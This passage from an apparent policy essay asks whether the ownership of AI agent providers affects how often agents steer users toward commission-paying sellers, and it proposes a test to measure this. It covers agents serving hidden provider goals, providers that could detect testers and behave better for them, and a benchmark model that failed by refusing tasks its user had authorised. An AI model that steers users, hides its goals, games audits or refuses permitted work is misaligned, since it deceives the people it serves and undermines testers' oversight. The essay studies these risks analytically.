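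Testers may be able to detect a hidden goal without seeing the provider's instructions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) treats this as a classification problem, in which an auditor must decide from a chatbot's replies alone whether the business running it has given it a hidden goal. The researchers built 15 models from five families to practise on. They note that chatbots supplied by outside firms already run on more than 10,000 websites, too many to inspect by hand.

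If testers published each month how often every provider's agent steers users in the provider's favour, a user could choose an investor-owned provider with a low rate and ignore its ownership. Similarly, investor-owned fertiliser producers won back the market after farmers became able to judge quality.

Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This objection matters less for steering than for other kinds of misconduct, because a tester can count how often the agent picks the worse policy without knowing why it does so. It matters more in court, where the woman would have to explain one decision.

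Auditors found problems with robo-advisers, programs that invest people's savings, but nobody with power over the firms fixed them. Each client answers a questionnaire, and the program assigns a risk category and a portfolio. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, review audits of American and European firms from about 2018 to 2020. Some questions had no effect on the category, and clients in the same category could get very different portfolios from different firms. Many firms also earned money from their own funds or from clients' idle cash. European rules had forced firms to document how they rated clients, but firms could still decide how to design the questionnaire and which default funds to choose. In the United States, the financial regulator proposed conflict-of-interest rules for the algorithms but withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected.

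Another obstacle is that usually only the provider can read an agent's tool calls, as Gamba and colleagues point out. These are the requests the agent sends to other programs, such as an insurer's quotation service, and they would show whether it ever consulted the insurer that sells policy A. The provider could also treat suspected testers better than other users, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

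Testing therefore reduces the need to rely on ownership structure only if someone pays for the tests, gets honest access to the agent and can penalize the provider for bad results. Users could be better off with an owner that discloses its records voluntarily, at least until the law requires it.

### The provider may not control the model

A credit union sets its own loan rates and a hospital hires its own nurses, but the provider of an AI agent often rents the model that makes the agent's decisions. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape a model's behaviour, so an agent's loyalty can't be judged by looking at only one of them.

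Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April. All four left users with most of the risk of relying on the answers, and none included a duty of loyalty. But a company that builds an agent on one of these models can accept such a duty in its own contract. Software companies that serve law firms already agree to act as the firms' agents within set limits, because the firms might otherwise lose the legal protection for their clients' secrets. Such a company could promise users that it will take no undisclosed commission even if the model's developer promises them nothing, but it could not honestly promise that the developer had trained the model without favouring anyone.

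Ad blockers, which remove advertisements from web pages, are a good precedent because they also act for users on someone else's system. Gamba and colleagues recount that in 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting through ads that met its standards, and charged larger advertisers for this. uBlock Origin, which an independent developer runs without any such scheme, let users decide what to block. This contrast supports the view that who runs an agent, and who pays for it, affects its loyalty. Google, the largest seller of the ads being blocked, later changed what extensions to its Chrome browser could do, citing security and speed. The change made uBlock Origin less useful on Chrome, although its ownership and aims had stayed the same. It still works fully on Firefox, which kept the older system.

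Agents could face the same difficulty. Most major providers use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to outside services. The Agentic AI Foundation now manages it and gives seats on its governing board to its top-paying members, including Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gamba and colleagues found that organisations representing users had no formal standing there. The nonprofit Consumer Reports has joined the foundation, but membership alone does not bring a board seat.

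The provider's ownership therefore matters less when the conflict of interest comes from the model or the standards. It can still matter indirectly, because a provider without a stake in any model developer is freer to switch models.

### Users of a general agent have less in common

Credit union members disagree about whether savers or borrowers should get the better rate. Members who own a general agent could disagree about much more, because one might use it to buy insurance twice a year, another to trade shares every day, and a third to write software. In Hansmann's theory, such differences raise the cost of ownership.

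An AI agent can avoid some of these arguments among members because it can follow a different instruction for each one, whereas a credit union has to offer similar borrowers the same rate. The agent could take commissions for members who want a free service and refuse them for those who prefer to pay.

The members would still have to agree on what to charge heavy users, which model to run, which requests to refuse and what new users get by default. Of these, defaults matter most, because people rarely change them. In one study that Gamba and colleagues cite, investors who had held only shares before joining a robo-adviser kept its default of 50% in shares, and first-time users were the least likely to change it. If the members' board made the free, commission-funded service the default, most newcomers would probably keep it.

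A provider could reduce disagreement by serving a narrower group, such as pharmacists or the residents of one country. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* describes a version of this, in which the nonprofit service invites its users to decide together on the system prompts for Switzerland and Singapore. This gives users a say over the text that a provider would use to steer them, which could matter more for a shopping agent than a vote for the board. Gamba and colleagues leave open how users with conflicting interests should settle their differences, and a small group of enthusiasts writing a prompt for a whole country would not settle them.

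### Nonprofit and publicly funded assistants today

Several organisations without ordinary investor ownership already run AI assistants, though most of these only answer questions.

| Assistant | Who runs it | Income | Underlying model | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumo | Proton, a Swiss company whose main shareholder is a nonprofit foundation | Subscriptions, with a limited free plan | Several, including Qwen 3.5, GLM 5.3 and Apertus 1.5 | Over 10 million people, by Proton's count |
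| Public AI | A nonprofit project | Grants | Apertus and other public models | Over 15,000 users in its first week, in September 2025 |
| AskCR | Consumer Reports, a nonprofit | Memberships, with a few free questions | Unnamed | Two million questions in about two years |
| Alpha Chat | Current AI, an international partnership | Funds the partnership raises; its goal is $2.5 billion over five years | Apertus | Experimental |

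Lumo is the closest match to the agent in the insurance example. In November 2026, Proton, best known for encrypted email, released a desktop version of Lumo that can search files, read email and use a browser. Banasiak (2026) reports that users choose which actions Lumo may take alone, which need their approval and which it may never take (*ChatGPT ma kolejnego rywala. Proton stawia na prywatność*). The paid plan costs about 32 złoty (roughly €8) a month in Poland, and Proton promises not to use conversations for training or personalised ads.

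Proton's *Lumo* describes the assistant as owned by a Swiss nonprofit, which simplifies the arrangement. Proton's founders and its first employee gave shares in the company to a new foundation. Startupticker.ch's *Proton founders establish foundation as primary shareholder* calls the foundation the primary shareholder, while heise online's *Proton* reports that it holds a majority. The difference matters because a primary shareholder with 40% could lose a vote that a majority shareholder would win. Proton's promises concern data and advertising, so a flat commission from the insurer behind policy B would not obviously break them.

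The model is another weak point. According to Proton's *Lumo privacy*, the company runs all its models on servers it controls and shares nothing from conversations with the models' developers, except anonymised feedback that users choose to give on Apertus 1.5's answers. But one of the models, Qwen, comes from Alibaba, which runs some of the world's largest online shops. Nothing suggests that Qwen favours Alibaba's products, but if it did, the foundation's shares in Proton would not remove the preference. Proton also keeps no logs, which protects the woman's medical history but means that an auditor would have to rely on records that users kept themselves. The European Open Source AI Index criticised Proton's claim that anyone can check its code, and ranked Lumo at launch as the least open assistant among those that advertised their openness.

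Public AI depends more heavily on outside organizations. Its *About us* names Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute among its funders, and the nonprofit Metagov is its legal sponsor. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) credits Amazon's cloud division, AWS, with helping to design the service, and AWS says its own filtering software checks every request. This dependence is probably harmless for a service that answers questions, but it would be awkward for one that recommended shops.

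Apertus is a model, and its developers do not run the assistants built on it. EPFL's *Apertus*, a page from one of the two universities that developed it, says the Swiss national supercomputing centre contributed over 10 million hours of processor time and the telephone company Swisscom gave further support. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the latest version is better at using tools, which agents need, but quotes a project leader who says it is not meant to compete with the leading private models. Volunteers and partners built the chatbot Alpha Chat on Apertus in seven weeks, and EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* stresses that the university does not operate it. Alpha Chat shows users every tool it uses. An agent that did the same would let the woman see which insurers it had consulted.

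Consumer Reports has perhaps the strongest claim to independence. According to Consumer Reports' *AskCR*, the service bases its answers on the organisation's own research and product data. Consumer Reports' *Two Million Questions in AskCR* adds that AskCR now also draws on partners' data, including data from a skin-product service developed with Mayo Clinic dermatologists. AskCR took 16 months to reach a million questions and seven more to reach two million, but it is still far smaller than ChatGPT, which has more than a billion users a week.

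Consumer Reports also ran an actual agent, Permission Slip, a free app launched in 2022 that asked companies to delete people's data or stop selling it. The app handled nearly five million requests. In 2026 Consumer Reports handed it to DeleteMe, a privacy company. Consumer Reports' *Permission Slip’s Next Chapter with DeleteMe* presents the transfer as a way to help the app grow. That may be true, but it also means that a nonprofit's users can end up with a different provider without any change in the nonprofit's own form.

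No published study appears to have compared how often these assistants and investor-owned ones steer users. Consumer Reports and Stanford are working on something close. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* plans a neutral service that would rate agents on loyalty and performance, and Greenwood has written a first set of tests for the project, covering 47 situations. A small OpenAI model, under a contract requiring loyalty, satisfied the final judge in 33 of the 40 consumer cases and all seven business ones. Its more interesting failures came from excessive caution, when it refused tasks the user had authorised.

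Only three of the 47 situations tested whether a seller's payment influenced the agent. The model passed all three, but an agent that gave in to such payments half the time would pass three such tests in a row one time in eight. The tests also used a stand-in, not a product from any provider. (Greenwood notes that Consumer Reports' own user agreement says it creates no fiduciary relationship with its users.)

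### A test of steering by ownership

A better test would compare providers that run the same model under different ownership. Apertus is an obvious choice because Lumo, Public AI and Alpha Chat already use it, and anyone can download it. Each provider would keep its own system prompt, shortlist of sellers and defaults, because owners influence an agent through these.

Researchers would write a few hundred purchasing tasks, such as buying insurance for a traveller with asthma, and experts would agree in advance which option suited each customer best. The researchers would then set up their own sellers and offer every provider the same commissions. In half of the tasks, chosen at random, the worse option would pay more, and in the other half the better one would. The steering rate is then

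S = w₁ − w₀

where w₁ is how often the agent picks the worse option when it pays more, and w₀ is how often it does so when it pays less. An agent that picks the worse policy 30% of the time when that policy pays more and 12% when it pays less has a steering rate of 18 points. A merely incompetent agent might get 20% wrong in both cases, which gives zero. Because chance decides which seller pays more, a model's liking for particular brands would mostly cancel out.

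Researchers would need a different measure for providers that refused commissions, such as how many policies the agent read before choosing one. They could then compare commission-funded and subscription-funded providers separately, to avoid mistaking a difference in income source for an effect of ownership.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Among providers that take commissions, nonprofit and user-owned ones steer less | Ownership restrains an agent even when the money is on offer |
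| Those that take commissions all steer alike, but fewer nonprofit and user-owned ones take them | Ownership works through the choice of income |
| All types accept commissions and steer at similar rates | The sceptics are right about ownership |
| PBCs steer less than ordinary companies but more than nonprofits | A charter helps, but less than removing shareholders |
| Nobody steers | Law, competition or the model's training is enough, or the providers recognised the test |

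If nonprofits are more faithful mainly because they refuse commissions, holding income constant by comparing only providers that accept them would hide that benefit. The researchers would have to report how many providers of each type accepted commissions and how those providers then behaved.

The greater difficulty is the number of providers. A thousand runs would measure one provider's error rate to within about two and a half points, but more runs cannot show whether that provider is typical of its type. The uncertainty in the average gap between two types of provider is roughly

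s × √(2/n)

where s is how much providers of the same type typically differ from one another and n is the number of each type. Suppose that nonprofits steer 10 points less than investor-owned companies, and that s is also 10 points. With three of each, the uncertainty is about 8 points, so the researchers could easily miss the gap. They would need about 17 of each to have a good chance of finding it. There are probably not 17 nonprofit agents that buy things, and those listed above mostly live on subscriptions or grants, so the group that takes commissions would be almost empty.

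Founders also choose their ownership structure, and people who give their shares to a privacy foundation probably cared about users beforehand. A provider that changes owner while keeping its users, as many hospitals did, would be better evidence. Permission Slip did this in 2026, but researchers would need a record of how it treated people before the handover to learn whether it treats them differently now.
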